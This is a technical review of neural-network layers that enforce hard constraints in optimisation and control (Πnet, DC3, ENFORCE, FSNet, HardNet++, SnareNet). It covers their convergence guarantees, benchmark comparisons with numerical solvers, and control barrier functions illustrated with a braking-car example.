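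The number of steps needed depends on the shape of the set and the scaling of the constraint matrix. With linear constraints, the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step, so each extra digit of accuracy takes about the same number of steps. With curved sets, the general bound is much weaker, and a tenfold smaller error can take ten times as many steps. On a problem with 1,000 variables, an automatic tuning procedure chose 350 steps for the original constraint matrix and 50 after rescaling its rows and columns.

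To train through the layer, a program could record every step and differentiate them all in reverse, which is called unrolling. That takes memory for each step. Πnet avoids it with the implicit function theorem. If Φ stands for one full step, the final s satisfies s = Φ(s, f). Differentiating both sides with respect to f gives

(I − ∂Φ/∂s) · ds/df = ∂Φ/∂f.

This is a single linear system whose size doesn't depend on how many steps the search took. Πnet solves it approximately and uses the last s in place of the true limit. Grontas and colleagues checked the resulting gradients against finite differences, and the discrepancy shrank quickly as they spent more effort on the linear system.

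On one benchmark, 25 passes through the training data took 28 seconds with Πnet's specialised method on a CPU, compared with about ten minutes with a general convex solver as the layer. Πnet's computation grows with the square of the number of variables if only limits such as demand change with the input, but with the cube if the matrix also changes, because the layer must then recompute a pseudoinverse. The restriction to convex sets is a more serious limitation because it rules out constraints such as staying outside an obstacle or satisfying a nonlinear equation.

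### Solving for some outputs and correcting the rest

DC3 (deep constraint completion and correction) was an early attempt to handle general nonlinear constraints. Its completion step predicts some outputs, z, and solves the equalities for the rest, like the one-step method described earlier. In the generator example, the network might predict 60 and 30 MW, which leaves 10 MW for the third generator. When the equations have no explicit solution, as in alternating-current power flow, DC3 uses Newton's method, which repeatedly solves linear approximations of the equations. The implicit function theorem again gives the gradient.

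The correction step then adjusts z by gradient descent on the sum of squared inequality violations, and updates the completed outputs so that the equalities still hold. The first generator is 10 MW over its limit, so the squared violation is 100 and its derivative is 20. With a step size of 0.25, the first step moves 5 MW to the third generator and gives [55; 30; 15]. The second gives [52.5; 30; 17.5], and each step halves the excess. The outputs approach [50; 30; 20] instead of the nearest feasible point, [50; 35; 15], because the third generator absorbs every change. Predicting a different set of outputs could lead to a different answer.

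Donti and colleagues state that the correction converges for linear constraints. For nonlinear constraints, they only expect it to work well, because training with a penalty should leave the network's outputs close to feasible and gradient descent usually works well from a close start. Grontas and colleagues had to reduce the correction's step size to 10⁻⁸ to get DC3 to learn on problems with 1,000 variables, and Nguyen and Donti found that it sometimes diverged on nonconvex problems because Newton's method failed during completion. Some problems also have no suitable split between predicted and completed outputs. *Only Project Once* (2026) describes design problems where the single equality is a neural network that takes every design variable as input. It concludes that DC3 would reduce to a penalty followed by gradient corrections on these problems.

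### Following a curve with straight lines

ENFORCE handles nonlinear equalities c(x, y) = 0 without dividing the outputs into two groups. Near any point, a smooth curve looks almost like its tangent line, and projecting onto a line or plane takes only a formula. If B is the matrix of derivatives of c with respect to the outputs, one step replaces y with

y − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹c(x, y).

The result lies on the tangent plane, so it is only near the curve. The layer then computes a tangent plane at the new point and repeats the step until the remaining error is below a tolerance.

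Lastrucci and Schweidtmann tested ENFORCE on a function with two outputs linked by y₁²/4 + x² + y₂ = 0. Suppose x = 1 and the network returns [1; −1], which makes the left side 0.25 instead of 0. The derivatives are [0.5, 1], so the step subtracts 0.2 × [0.5; 1] and gives [0.9; −1.2], where the error is 0.0025. The next step reduces the error to about 0.0000002. The error shrinks quickly because the gap between a curve and its tangent is proportional to the square of the distance moved, so good initial predictions need few steps. The training loss encourages such predictions by penalizing the distance between the raw and corrected outputs, which roughly halved the number of steps needed after training.

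Projection onto a curve, unlike orthogonal projection onto a convex set, can move a prediction further from the true answer. ENFORCE therefore uses its projections during training only when they improve the predictions.

Two details limit the guarantee. Lastrucci and Schweidtmann don't prove that the steps converge, although they note a similarity to an established optimisation method whose theory might provide a proof. Their stopping rule can also apply the tolerance to the average error over a batch, as it did in the main test, so the error on a single output can exceed the tolerance.

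ENFORCE doesn't cover inequalities. Rewriting g(y) ≤ 0 as the equality ReLU(g(y)) = 0 doesn't work, because when the inequality holds strictly, its row of derivatives is zero and BBᵀ has no inverse. In one *Only Project Once* test problem with constraints of this form, 95.6% of the rows were zero at the end of the search. *DiffSlack* (2026) avoids this problem by adding learnable slack variables, which turn each inequality into an equality (a textbook form is g(y) + s² = 0), and then projecting onto the equalities in repeated steps.

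### Reducing the total violation

FSNet treats feasibility as a separate optimisation problem. It sums the squared violations of all equality and inequality constraints into a single function φ(y), then minimises φ without constraints, starting from the network's prediction. Nguyen and Donti analyse this search for plain gradient descent, but in their experiments they use L-BFGS, a faster method that estimates curvature from earlier gradients.

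FSNet cannot use Πnet's shortcut for the gradient, which relies on the raw output f appearing in the equation that defines the final answer. FSNet's prediction is only the starting point of a search for a minimum of φ, and the conditions for that minimum do not contain the prediction. FSNet therefore unrolls the search, meaning that it differentiates through the search steps. To save memory, it can differentiate through only the first few steps. The resulting error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps included, provided φ is strongly convex near the solution.

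The convergence theorem needs φ to be L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. It also needs the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition,

‖∇φ(y)‖² ≥ 2μ(φ(y) − φ*),

where μ is a positive constant and φ* is the lowest value of φ, which is zero if a feasible point exists. The condition rules out places where the slope is zero but the violation is not. When both assumptions hold, each step of gradient descent multiplies φ by at most 1 − μ/L.

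Obstacles easily break the PŁ condition. Suppose the output is a position y on a line, an obstacle requires y² ≥ 1, and another limit requires y ≥ −0.5. Every position from 1 upwards is feasible. But if the network predicts −0.4, the shortest way out of the obstacle is to the left. Gradient descent with small steps moves left past −0.5, where the second limit begins to oppose the movement, and settles at about −0.88, violating the obstacle constraint by 0.22 and the other by 0.38. More steps won't help, because the slope of φ is zero there.

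Nguyen and Donti report that FSNet works well even on problems that don't meet their assumptions, with near-zero constraint violations on all the nonconvex problems they tried. These results are encouraging for those problems, but for a new one, an engineer would have to either check the condition, which is hard when there are many outputs, or test for traps like this one.

### Damped steps for nonlinear inequalities

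HardNet++ extends HardNet-Aff to nonlinear constraints bˡ ≤ c(y) ≤ bᵘ. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, begin with the obvious generalisation, which is to replace the constraints with linear approximations at the current point, apply the HardNet-Aff formula, and repeat. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of c, and let r list the violations, with zeros for satisfied constraints. The step would be

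y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹r.

This can fail because HardNet-Aff holds satisfied constraints at their current values. Suppose the constraints are y₂ ≤ 2 and y₁² + y₂² ≤ 1, and the raw output is [1; 1.5]. The first constraint holds, so every step keeps y₂ at 1.5. No point with y₂ = 1.5 lies in the unit disc, so the violation of the second constraint can never fall below 1.25. The first step goes to [−0.125; 1.5] and the second to [4.94; 1.5]. *SnareNet* (Chu, Boukas and Udell, 2026) illustrates the same problem with two overlapping discs and a raw output at the centre of one of them. The formula requires a point that is both at that centre and inside the other disc, which is impossible.

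HardNet++ adds a damping term ε > 0:

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r.

This step minimises ‖r + Jδ‖² + ε‖δ‖² over moves δ. The first term still discourages changes to satisfied constraints, but now allows small ones if they reduce violations elsewhere. The second term keeps the move short, so it stays where the linear approximation is accurate. Damping also guarantees that the inverse exists, even with more constraints than outputs.

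In the example, the derivatives at [1; 1.5] are J = [0, 1; 2, 3] and the violations are r = [0; 2.25]. With ε = 1, JJᵀ + I = [2, 3; 3, 14], and solving the linear system gives [−0.355; 0.237]. Multiplying by Jᵀ gives [0.474; 0.355], which the layer subtracts from the raw output.

| Step | y | Violation of y₁² + y₂² ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1; 1.5] | 2.25 |
| 1 | [0.526; 1.145] | 0.587 |
| 2 | [0.396; 1.003] | 0.162 |
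| 3 | [0.360; 0.958] | 0.048 |

After that, each step cuts the violation to about 31% of its previous value, and the thirteenth step brings it below one millionth. The violation never reaches zero, because damping makes each step slightly too short and the disc curves away from the linear approximation. A designer who needs a feasible point can aim for a slightly smaller disc. With a limit of 0.999 instead of 1, the seventh step lands inside the original disc. This works only for inequalities, since an equality has no interior.

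SnareNet uses the same update. Chu and colleagues write it as a Newton step with Levenberg–Marquardt regularisation, a standard way to stabilise such steps, but the two formulas are algebraically identical. SnareNet adds a different way of training.

### When the damped steps converge

Goertzen and colleagues prove convergence for V(y) = ½‖r(y)‖², half the sum of squared violations. They need three conditions:

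- V is L-smooth, so a short enough step in a downhill direction really does lower it.
- V satisfies the PŁ condition ½‖∇V‖² ≥ μ(V − V*), where V* is the lowest value of V, so the slope vanishes only where the violation is as small as possible.
- The constraint function c is G-Lipschitz, meaning that its values change by at most G times the distance moved. This limits how much the matrix in the update can shrink a step.

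If a feasible point exists and ε > L/2, then after k steps

V(y_k) ≤ (1 − 2μc(ε))ᵏ V(y₀),

where c(ε) is the smaller of 1/ε − L/(2ε²) and 1/(ε + G²) − L/(2(ε + G²)²).

The proof compares the update with gradient descent. The gradient of V is Jᵀr, and the damped step rescales its components by factors between 1/(ε + G²) and 1/ε. When ε > L/2, these factors are small enough that, by smoothness, V falls by at least c(ε)‖∇V‖². The PŁ condition then implies that each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining violation.

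For the disc, the constants are L = 17.5, μ = 4 and G² = 14 among points no further from the origin than [1; 1.5]. The theorem therefore requires damping ε above 8.75. With ε = 17.5, it guarantees that V falls by at least 18% per step. The run above used ε = 1, which the theorem doesn't cover, yet V fell by about 90% per step. So the conditions are sufficient for convergence but far from necessary, and following them strictly can slow the layer down.

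The paper's own experiment, a control problem with an obstacle, also lies outside the theorem. It used ε = 0.3, which requires L to be below 0.6, but L is at least 1 because each equation of motion contains the next position with a coefficient of one. The PŁ condition also fails exactly at the obstacle's centre, where every direction out is equally good and the slope is zero. The layer still worked well on average, although the largest error in the equations of motion was 0.058 after 500 steps. The theorem is best read as an explanation of why damping helps. It guarantees the result for a particular system only once someone has established that system's constants.

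PŁ holds if the derivatives of the violated constraints remain linearly independent, by a fixed margin, throughout the search. Such independence is impossible when more constraints are violated at once than there are outputs. *Only Project Once* describes a test from the SnareNet paper with 500 constraints and 100 outputs, in which the layer did not converge within its 100-step limit. Chu and colleagues recommend the method for problems with far fewer constraints than outputs, which excludes many dispatch problems.

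### Loosening the constraints during training

An untrained network's outputs can be far from feasible. A strict layer then needs many search steps to correct them, and the network may converge to poor solutions. Min and Azizan switch their layer off for the first part of training and use a penalty instead. Nguyen and Donti keep theirs on but add a penalty whenever the network's raw output violates the constraints by a very large amount.

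SnareNet begins with looser constraints. During training pass t, its layer enforces

ℓ − ε(t) ≤ g(y) ≤ u + ε(t),

where ε(t) is now a slack and not a damping constant. It starts large enough for the untrained network's outputs to count as feasible, then falls steadily to zero, and the last part of training uses the true constraints. The network can first look for good solutions in a large set and adapt as the set shrinks.

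*Convex-SKM-Net* (2026) tested this schedule separately from the rest of the method. After 50 training passes, the average optimality gap was 6.2% with the shrinking set and 13.1% without it. After 100 passes, the gaps were 4.7% and 8.7%, so longer training removed only part of the difference. In every case, all 1,024 test instances met the constraints to within a tolerance of 0.001. The largest violations were between 0.0008 and 0.001, as expected, since the layer stops as soon as it reaches the tolerance.

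### Exact and asymptotic feasibility

A layer is exactly feasible if its formula gives a feasible point for every raw output. It is asymptotically feasible if the violation approaches zero as the number of steps grows. Some finite number of steps then meets any given tolerance, but that number depends on the input and the raw output. A fixed number of steps therefore gives no fixed bound on the violation, which is why Min and Azizan object to iterative layers. In the generator example, each step cuts the excess to a third, so an initial excess ten times larger takes about two more steps. It can take far more near a trap or an almost flat region.

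Unlike a penalty-trained network, these layers compute the violation as they run, so a program can detect a failed search before anyone uses the output. The program must check the violation, not just whether the search has stopped. SnareNet, for example, also stops when its steps become very short, which happens when the search gets stuck at an infeasible point as well as when it reaches a feasible one.

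The table assumes that a feasible output exists for every input. It includes the one-step layers for comparison.

| Guarantee | Method | Constraints covered | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always feasible | HardNet-Aff | Linear, input-dependent | Full row rank |
| Always feasible | CAffNet | Linear, input-dependent | Few enough subsets to compute |
| Always feasible | RAYEN | Fixed convex sets of four common types | A known interior point |
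| Always feasible | Πnet, equalities only | Linear equalities | None; exact after any number of steps |
| Feasible in the limit | Πnet, inequalities | Convex, input-dependent | For curved sets, a strictly feasible point |
| Feasible in the limit | OptNet | Linear | The solver runs to convergence |
| Feasible in the limit | HardNet-Cvx | Convex, input-dependent | The solver runs to convergence |
| Feasible in the limit | DC3, linear case | Linear equalities and inequalities | A valid choice of predicted outputs and a suitable step size |
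| Feasible if conditions hold | DC3, nonlinear case | Nonlinear equalities and inequalities | Completion and correction both converge; no general proof |
| Feasible if conditions hold | ENFORCE | Smooth nonlinear equalities | The repeated projections reach the tolerance; no proof |
| Feasible if conditions hold | FSNet | Nonlinear equalities and inequalities | Smoothness and PŁ |
| Feasible if conditions hold | HardNet++ | Nonlinear equalities and inequalities | Smoothness, PŁ, Lipschitz constraints and enough damping |
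| Feasible if conditions hold | SnareNet | Nonlinear equalities and inequalities | As for HardNet++, since the update is the same |

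## How do learned solvers compare with numerical solvers?

A fair comparison between learned and numerical solvers measures how often the answers break constraints, how large the optimality gap is, and the total time taken, including training. Published tests cover violations and gaps fairly well, but their speed claims need more scrutiny.

### The standard test problem

Many of these methods share a test problem that Donti and colleagues introduced with DC3:

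minimise ½yᵀQy + pᵀsin(y) subject to Ay ≤ b and Cy = x.

The sine term can add local minima to what would otherwise be an ordinary quadratic program, so a solver may return one that isn't the global minimum. Only x, the right-hand side of the equality constraints, changes between instances. The networks need no solved examples because the training loss is the objective itself.

Min and Azizan used problems with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and trained on 10,000 random values of x. They ran the experiments on an Intel Xeon processor and an Nvidia V100 GPU, and used IPOPT, a standard solver for nonlinear problems, as the reference.

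| Method | Objective | Inequalities broken | Equalities broken | Solution time | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | −14.28 | 0 | 0 | 1,182 ms | none |
| Plain network | −27.43 | 12 | 50 | 0.3 ms | 78 s |
| Penalty in training | −13.13 | 0 | 50 | 0.4 ms | 78 s |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 ms | 60 min |
| HardNet-Aff | −14.10 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 ms | 22 min |

The plain network's objective is lower than IPOPT's only because its solutions violate the constraints. HardNet-Aff's objective is within 1.3% of IPOPT's, and its solutions satisfy every constraint. The penalty-trained network runs much faster than HardNet-Aff, but it violates every equality constraint and its objective is 8% away from IPOPT's.

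Feasibility is easier to achieve in this test than in most real problems. Zhao and colleagues explain that the way b is set guarantees that the point C⁺x satisfies every constraint for every x in the test range. A single matrix multiplication therefore gives a feasible answer, with no solver or training. The test mostly measures how good a feasible answer a method can find.

### More constraints than outputs

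Zhao and colleagues tested HardNet-Aff on a problem with more constraints than outputs, where its guarantee no longer applies, so they added a penalty to its training. The problem had the same objective, with five variables, five inequalities and three equalities. HardNet-Aff violated 1.8% of the inequalities and 99.98% of the equalities, with the largest equality violation averaging 0.014. CAffNet violated no constraints, and its average objective was −0.3433, compared with −0.3494 for IPOPT and −0.3183 for HardNet-Aff.

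CAffNet was about 20 times faster than the numerical solver IPOPT but more than 700 times slower than HardNet. For 1,000 test problems, HardNet took 1.8 ms, CAffNet 1,298 ms and IPOPT 25,707 ms, with the networks running on a V100 GPU. CAffNet's guarantee slowed it down because it required many candidate points. A faster, reduced version of CAffNet reached the same objective value.

A feasible solution can still be a poor one. When Zhao and colleagues replaced CAffNet's feedforward network with a transformer, the modified model still satisfied every constraint, but its average objective was only −0.16.

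### Larger problems and curved constraints

Grontas and colleagues ran the standard test on an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU, at its usual size and at a larger size with 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. They counted an answer as optimal if it violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and its gap was at most 5%. Πnet met both thresholds by a margin at both sizes, but DC3's violations and gaps on the larger problem were too large for practical use. On the smaller problem, Πnet's average gap was 0.2% after 8 seconds of training and 0.07% after 50 seconds.

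Nguyen and Donti tested FSNet on a wider range of constraints, including quadratic and second-order cone constraints. Each problem had 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. (Their tables list 100 of each for the quadratic programs, but 100 independent equalities would leave nothing to optimise.) The total constraint violation averaged about 0.0001 per problem. The table compares FSNet on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 8000 GPU with numerical solvers on an Intel Xeon E5-2670 v2 processor. A speed-up below 1 means FSNet was slower.

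| Problem type | Average gap | Speed-up, 2,000 problems in parallel | Speed-up, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program | 0.015% | 31 | 0.8 |
| Quadratic constraints | 0.035% | 104 | 6 |
| Cone constraints | 0.16% | 1,126 | 18 |
| Nonconvex quadratic program | 0.15% | 87 | 2.7 |
| Nonconvex quadratic constraints | −0.7% | 981 | 37 |
| Nonconvex cone constraints | −2,300% | 2,995 | 117 |

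The negative gaps mean that FSNet found lower objectives than IPOPT while staying feasible to within small tolerances. This can happen on nonconvex problems because IPOPT guarantees at best a local optimum. FSNet isn't consistently better, though, since its gap ranged from −19% to +9% across instances with nonconvex quadratic constraints. The −2,300% gap probably reflects division by solver objectives close to zero, so it is a poor measure of how much better the answers were. The distribution of raw objective values is more informative, and it favours FSNet on that problem.

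### Fleets of vehicles and wireless networks

Grontas and colleagues also used Πnet to plan paths for fleets of 5 and 15 vehicles over 25 time steps. The network takes the start and end positions and outputs candidate accelerations, and the equations of motion then give the speeds and positions. The layer enforces those equations, the start and end positions, and limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The objective combines control effort, a preference for certain places and the area the fleet covers. The largest fleet problem had 2,280 decision variables, and a separate test with one vehicle and 750 time steps had about 9,000.

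The plotted paths follow the different objectives as intended, but the paper reports no violation sizes, optimality gaps or running times for them. Grontas and colleagues argue that a traditional solver would struggle because the objective has no closed form, yet their appendix gives a formula for each term in the fleet problem. The larger limitation is that no constraint keeps the vehicles apart. The layer can project each vehicle's path separately because no constraint involves two vehicles at once. Collision avoidance would prevent this and make the feasible set nonconvex, which Πnet can't handle directly. They leave collision avoidance to future work.

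For a more realistic application, Zhang and Sun simulated a base station with 20 antennas that serves three users. The task is to maximise a weighted sum of the users' data rates within a power budget, while keeping each user's signal strong enough relative to interference and noise. They used 700 training samples and 300 test samples for each radio scenario. The reference was WMMSE, an iterative algorithm, combined with a convex relaxation.

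Networks with DC3 had violation rates near zero, as did networks with HoP, a layer that turns a predicted direction and length into a feasible point. A penalty-trained network reached competitive data rates but violated constraints relatively often. Among the methods with hard constraints, the best data rates came from DC3 attached to a network whose layers imitate the steps of WMMSE. These results support using a constraint layer when power and signal limits are strict, but they don't show a speed advantage, because Zhang and Sun report neither running times nor hardware.

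### Does the layer have to be active during training?

Attaching the layer after training is simpler and takes less computation, but it gave worse answers in the RAYEN test described earlier. Min, Sonar and Azizan (2024) tested this on the standard problem with 100 variables in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Universal Approximation Guarantees*, the first version of the HardNet paper. All three networks below gave feasible answers, and IPOPT's objective was again −14.28.

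| Training | Objective after projection |
|---|---|
| With the layer active | −13.78 |
| With a penalty, layer added afterwards | −12.18 |
| Without constraints, layer added afterwards | 768 |

The unconstrained network learned to produce answers far outside the feasible set, where the objective was very low, and the projection then moved them a long way without accounting for the objective. A penalty keeps the raw answers closer to feasible, so the projection reduces solution quality less.

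Projecting an unconstrained network's output onto the feasible set can miss the best feasible answer. In a simple example from Grontas and colleagues, the constraint is y ≤ x and the network learns the objective's minimum, y = x + 2. Projection moves this answer to y = x, but the best feasible answer is y = x − 2, another local minimum. With a linear objective, there may be no unconstrained minimum to learn, in which case the network's outputs grow without limit during training.

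On its own version of the standard problem, one study compared Πnet with a penalty-trained network that received the same projection layer only at test time. After about 8 seconds of training each, the average gap was 0.2% for Πnet and 2.2% for the other network. Further training improved only Πnet.

Running the layer during training isn't enough if the gradient doesn't pass through it. When Nguyen and Donti blocked the gradient through FSNet's search for a feasible point, the average gaps on the three convex problem types rose to 14%, 37% and 181%. When they let it pass through just the first ten search steps, the gaps were 0.015%, 0.03% and 0.14%.

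Control policies also performed worse when researchers added the constraint layer only after training. On the steering task with two obstacles, Min and colleagues measured an average cost of 462 with the layer active in training and 1,488 when they added it to an unconstrained network afterwards. In a similar test by Zhao and colleagues, the robot with the projection added after training got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal.

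### An aircraft advisory with a slow projection

Min and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Their network receives the state of the pilot's own aircraft and the relative state of an intruder, and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. They selected five safety properties with a convex form and expressed them as 17 inequalities on the scores.

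Training with the projection layer active, after a warm-up with penalties, gave a test loss of 7.69, while adding the layer only after training gave 8.15. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.74 and 1.32 over three runs). One likely reason is that this network learned from labelled examples instead of from an objective that pulled it out of the feasible set. Even without the layer, it broke only 0.11 of the 17 constraints on average, so the projection had little to correct. The harm from a late projection seems to depend on how far the network's raw outputs fall outside the feasible set.

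The layer was still necessary at test time, even though the network had been trained through it. With the layer switched off, the trained network's largest violation averaged 0.38, compared with 0.67 for a plain network.

Keeping the layer on was slow because this test used a general convex solver for the projection. Each input took 1.7 microseconds without the projection and 9,367 with it, about 5,600 times as long, so the network's own speed hardly affected the total. Nine milliseconds is still short compared with a pilot's reaction time, but it could be a problem on avionics hardware with strict computing limits.

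### Are the speed comparisons fair?

Learned solvers achieve their largest speed-ups when they solve many problems at once. A GPU can pass a thousand inputs through a network in little more time than it needs for one, whereas a numerical solver usually handles each problem separately. Grontas and colleagues report median times for both single problems and batches, shown below. The numerical solvers are IPOPT for the standard test, OSQP for quadratic programs and SCS for cone programs.

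| Problem | Variables | Solver, one problem | Πnet, one problem | Solver, 1,024 problems | Πnet, 1,024 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 100 | 33 ms | 5.6 ms | 42 s | 0.013 s |
| Standard test | 1,000 | 10.2 s | 6.3 ms | 3 hours | 0.28 s |
| Quadratic program | 100 | 0.6 ms | 5.5 ms | 0.62 s | 0.013 s |
| Quadratic program | 1,000 | 60 ms | 6.3 ms | 62 s | 0.28 s |
| Cone program | 50 | 0.05 ms | 9.1 ms | 0.046 s | 0.023 s |
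| Cone program | 1,000 | 10.7 ms | 12.2 ms | 11 s | 0.91 s |

For a single small convex problem, the numerical solver is much faster. At 1,000 variables, SCS and Πnet take about the same time on one cone program, although the paper's text describes Πnet as faster. The single-problem columns are relevant to a controller that needs one answer at a time, and the batch columns to tasks such as simulating thousands of demand scenarios for a power grid.

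Part of the learned solvers' speed advantage on batches comes from hardware. On the 100-variable standard test, Πnet solves 1,024 problems about 3,200 times faster than IPOPT. But IPOPT's 42 seconds is roughly what it would need to solve them one after another, and the test machine's processor has 64 cores. With perfect use of all 64, IPOPT would take about 0.65 seconds. Πnet takes 0.096 seconds on the same processor without the GPU, so by this rough calculation its advantage on equal hardware could be as small as sevenfold. The gap is much larger on the 1,000-variable version, where IPOPT would still need almost three minutes after a 64-fold speedup. Nguyen and Donti are more careful in their parallel tests, where they kept the numerical solvers' processor close to full use, but that processor dates from 2013 and the GPU from 2018.

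Solver settings can change the result just as much. Reusing calculations across problems with the same structure cut OSQP's time on the 1,000-variable quadratic program from 666 ms to the 60 ms in the table. Calling SCS directly on the small cone program was about 15 times faster than calling it through CVXPY, a popular modelling package. The IPOPT figures are less clear. Grontas and colleagues give a median of 33 ms in one table and 972 ms in another for the same type of small problem, without explaining the difference. Πnet is 6 times faster than IPOPT by the first figure and about 170 times faster by the second. Min and Azizan report times for the test set, but they don't say in the main text whether IPOPT's 1,182 ms is for one problem or all of them.

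A learned solver also has to solve enough problems to make up for its training time. If IPOPT takes 33 ms per problem, Πnet makes up for its 8 seconds of training after about 290 problems solved one at a time. HardNet-Aff, which trains for 22 minutes, would need around 40,000 problems at the same IPOPT speed, or about 1,100 if IPOPT takes 1.2 seconds per problem. CAffNet's test had only five variables, but training took 3.7 hours (10,000 passes at 1.3 seconds each). It would need roughly 550,000 problems, which is more than five years of grid dispatch at one problem every five minutes. An operator who needs answers within milliseconds may still accept the long training, because it happens in advance.

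For repeated problems, a better baseline would be a warm-started solver, which starts from the solution to a similar problem or from a network's guess. The standard test draws each x at random, so it leaves out slowly changing sequences, where the previous solution would help most. Nguyen and Donti acknowledge that researchers have chosen between replacing solvers and speeding them up largely on philosophical grounds, without rigorous comparison. That comparison is probably the most important one missing for dispatch, where each problem closely resembles the last.

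The standard tests also draw their problems from the same range as the training problems. A layer with an unconditional guarantee keeps its answers feasible outside that range, provided a feasible answer exists, but the optimality gap may grow. Min and Azizan did test outside the training range, but only on the small curve-fitting problem described earlier, which had a single output. Changes in the problem's structure are harder to handle. When a power line fails, the constraint matrix changes, and a network trained with a fixed matrix has no input that describes the failure. The layer can enforce the new constraints if an engineer supplies them, but the network will still pass it answers suited to the old grid.

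## How does a limit on each action keep a system safe over time?

The constraint layers compared so far make each answer feasible on its own, but a controller can give only feasible commands and still crash, as in the braking car example. A control barrier function addresses this by converting a requirement on all future states into a limit on the current action, which a constraint layer can then enforce.

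### The barrier condition

Most work on barrier functions concerns control-affine systems, in which the action enters the equations of motion linearly:

ṡ = f(s) + g(s)u.

Here ṡ is the rate at which the state s changes, f(s) is the rate of change without any action, and g(s) sets how strongly the action u affects each part of the state. For the car, the state is the distance d to the wall and the speed v. The action is the acceleration a, which is negative when the car brakes. The distance shrinks at the rate v whatever the driver does, and the speed changes at the rate a.

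The designer picks a function h that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it, and allows only actions for which

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. It has to fall more slowly as the state gets closer to the edge of the set, and at the edge, where h = 0, it cannot fall at all.

The condition ḣ + αh ≥ 0 keeps the system safe because it makes the derivative of h·e^(αt), which is (ḣ + αh)·e^(αt), non-negative. So h at time t is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), and a system that starts with h ≥ 0 never leaves the safe set. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version, in which any continuous, strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace αh, but the action must vary without jumps. The argument assumes an exact model and continuous updates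 of the action, which real controllers only approximate.

By the chain rule,

ḣ = ∇h(s)ᵀf(s) + ∇h(s)ᵀg(s)u,

where ∇h(s) lists the derivatives of h with respect to each part of the state. For a given state, everything here except u is a known number, so the barrier condition is a linear constraint on the action. Its coefficients change with the state, which makes it an input-dependent constraint of the kind that HardNet-Aff and CAffNet can enforce.

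### The car's barrier calculation

The car's brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s², and its safety margin is h = d − v²/10. The margin changes at the rate ḣ = −v − (v/5)a. Substituting this into the barrier condition and solving for the acceleration gives

a ≤ −5 + 5αh/v.

At 12 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, the margin is 12 − 10 = 2 metres. With α = 1, the acceleration must be at most −5 + 1 = −4 m/s², so the car has to use at least 80% of its full braking power.

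The limit requires full braking only when the margin falls to zero, and it never requires more than that while h ≥ 0. Every state in the safe set therefore has at least one permitted action that satisfies the condition, which makes h a valid barrier function.

The distance alone, h = d, isn't a valid barrier function. Its derivative is ḣ = −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the barrier condition becomes v ≤ αd. At 8 metres and 10 m/s with α = 1, the condition fails, and a constraint layer can't fix it at that moment with any braking command, because every coefficient of the action is zero.

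Min and Azizan met the same problem with their simulated vehicle, which they steer through its accelerations. Their function h measures how far the vehicle is from an elliptical obstacle. Its derivative depends only on position, heading and speed, so the accelerations don't appear in it. They use a standard remedy, a higher-order barrier function, which replaces h with ḣ + κh for some κ > 0. If the new function stays non-negative, so does h, and the accelerations appear in the new function's derivative. The vehicle must now limit how fast it approaches an obstacle, which is stricter than not touching it.

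For the car, the remedy gives κd − v, so the speed must stay below κ times the distance. The barrier condition then requires

a ≤ α(κd − v) − κv.

With α = κ = 1, the limit at 12 metres and 10 m/s is −8 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver. Setting κ = 0.5 fixes this for speeds up to 10 m/s, but a car travelling at 10 m/s must then stay at least 20 metres from the wall, twice its stopping distance. The remedy gives a condition that involves the action, but the designer still has to check that the machine can meet it.

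### Staying close to a nominal controller

The usual way to apply a barrier function is to start from a nominal controller, designed without regard to safety, and change its action as little as possible. At each state, the controller solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom(s)‖² subject to the barrier condition for every barrier function.

With one barrier function, this quadratic program reduces to the one-step projection formula. If the car's driver coasts at 12 metres, the program changes the acceleration from 0 to −4 m/s². If the driver is already braking at 4.5 m/s², the program leaves the acceleration unchanged.

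With several barrier functions, most implementations run a numerical solver at every time step. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, explain that this can be unacceptable because an aircraft maker would have to certify the solver for every flight scenario, and the solver might not finish in time or might make numerical errors. They instead divide the states into regions according to which constraints hold with equality, and derive an algebraic formula for the best action in each region. Ten constraints can produce up to 1,024 regions, so searching all of them at every step would be slow. Their controller keeps using the current region's formula until a simple test detects that the state has left the region, and only then calls a solver.

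Several barrier functions can each be valid on their own even when no action satisfies all of them. For example, a car might have to brake hard for a wall but also avoid braking hard because a lorry is close behind. Designers can merge the functions into one, but Mestres and colleagues warn that this may shrink the safe set and doesn't guarantee that a permitted action exists.

### Optimising the whole trajectory

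The quadratic program optimizes only the current action. If the nominal controller steers straight toward an obstacle, the program leaves its actions unchanged until they would violate the barrier condition, even when turning earlier would have led to a much lower total loss. A policy with a constraint layer can learn to turn earlier. During training, a simulator runs the policy over whole trajectories, with the layer enforcing the barrier condition at every step, and gradient descent reduces the total loss.

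Min and Azizan compared the two approaches on their steering task. The vehicle is a unicycle, which can change its forward speed and turning rate. It starts at rest near [−4; 0] and has to get past the two obstacles to approach the origin. The cost is mostly the squared distance to the origin. Each network adds a correction to the same nominal controller, and training used 1,000 random starting points with 50 steps of 0.02 seconds each.

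| Controller | Average cost | Largest accumulated violation |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier quadratic program | 948 | 0 |
| Plain network | 422 | 158 |
| Penalty in training | 480 | 7 |
| DC3 | 480 | 7 |
| HardNet-Aff | 519 | 0 |

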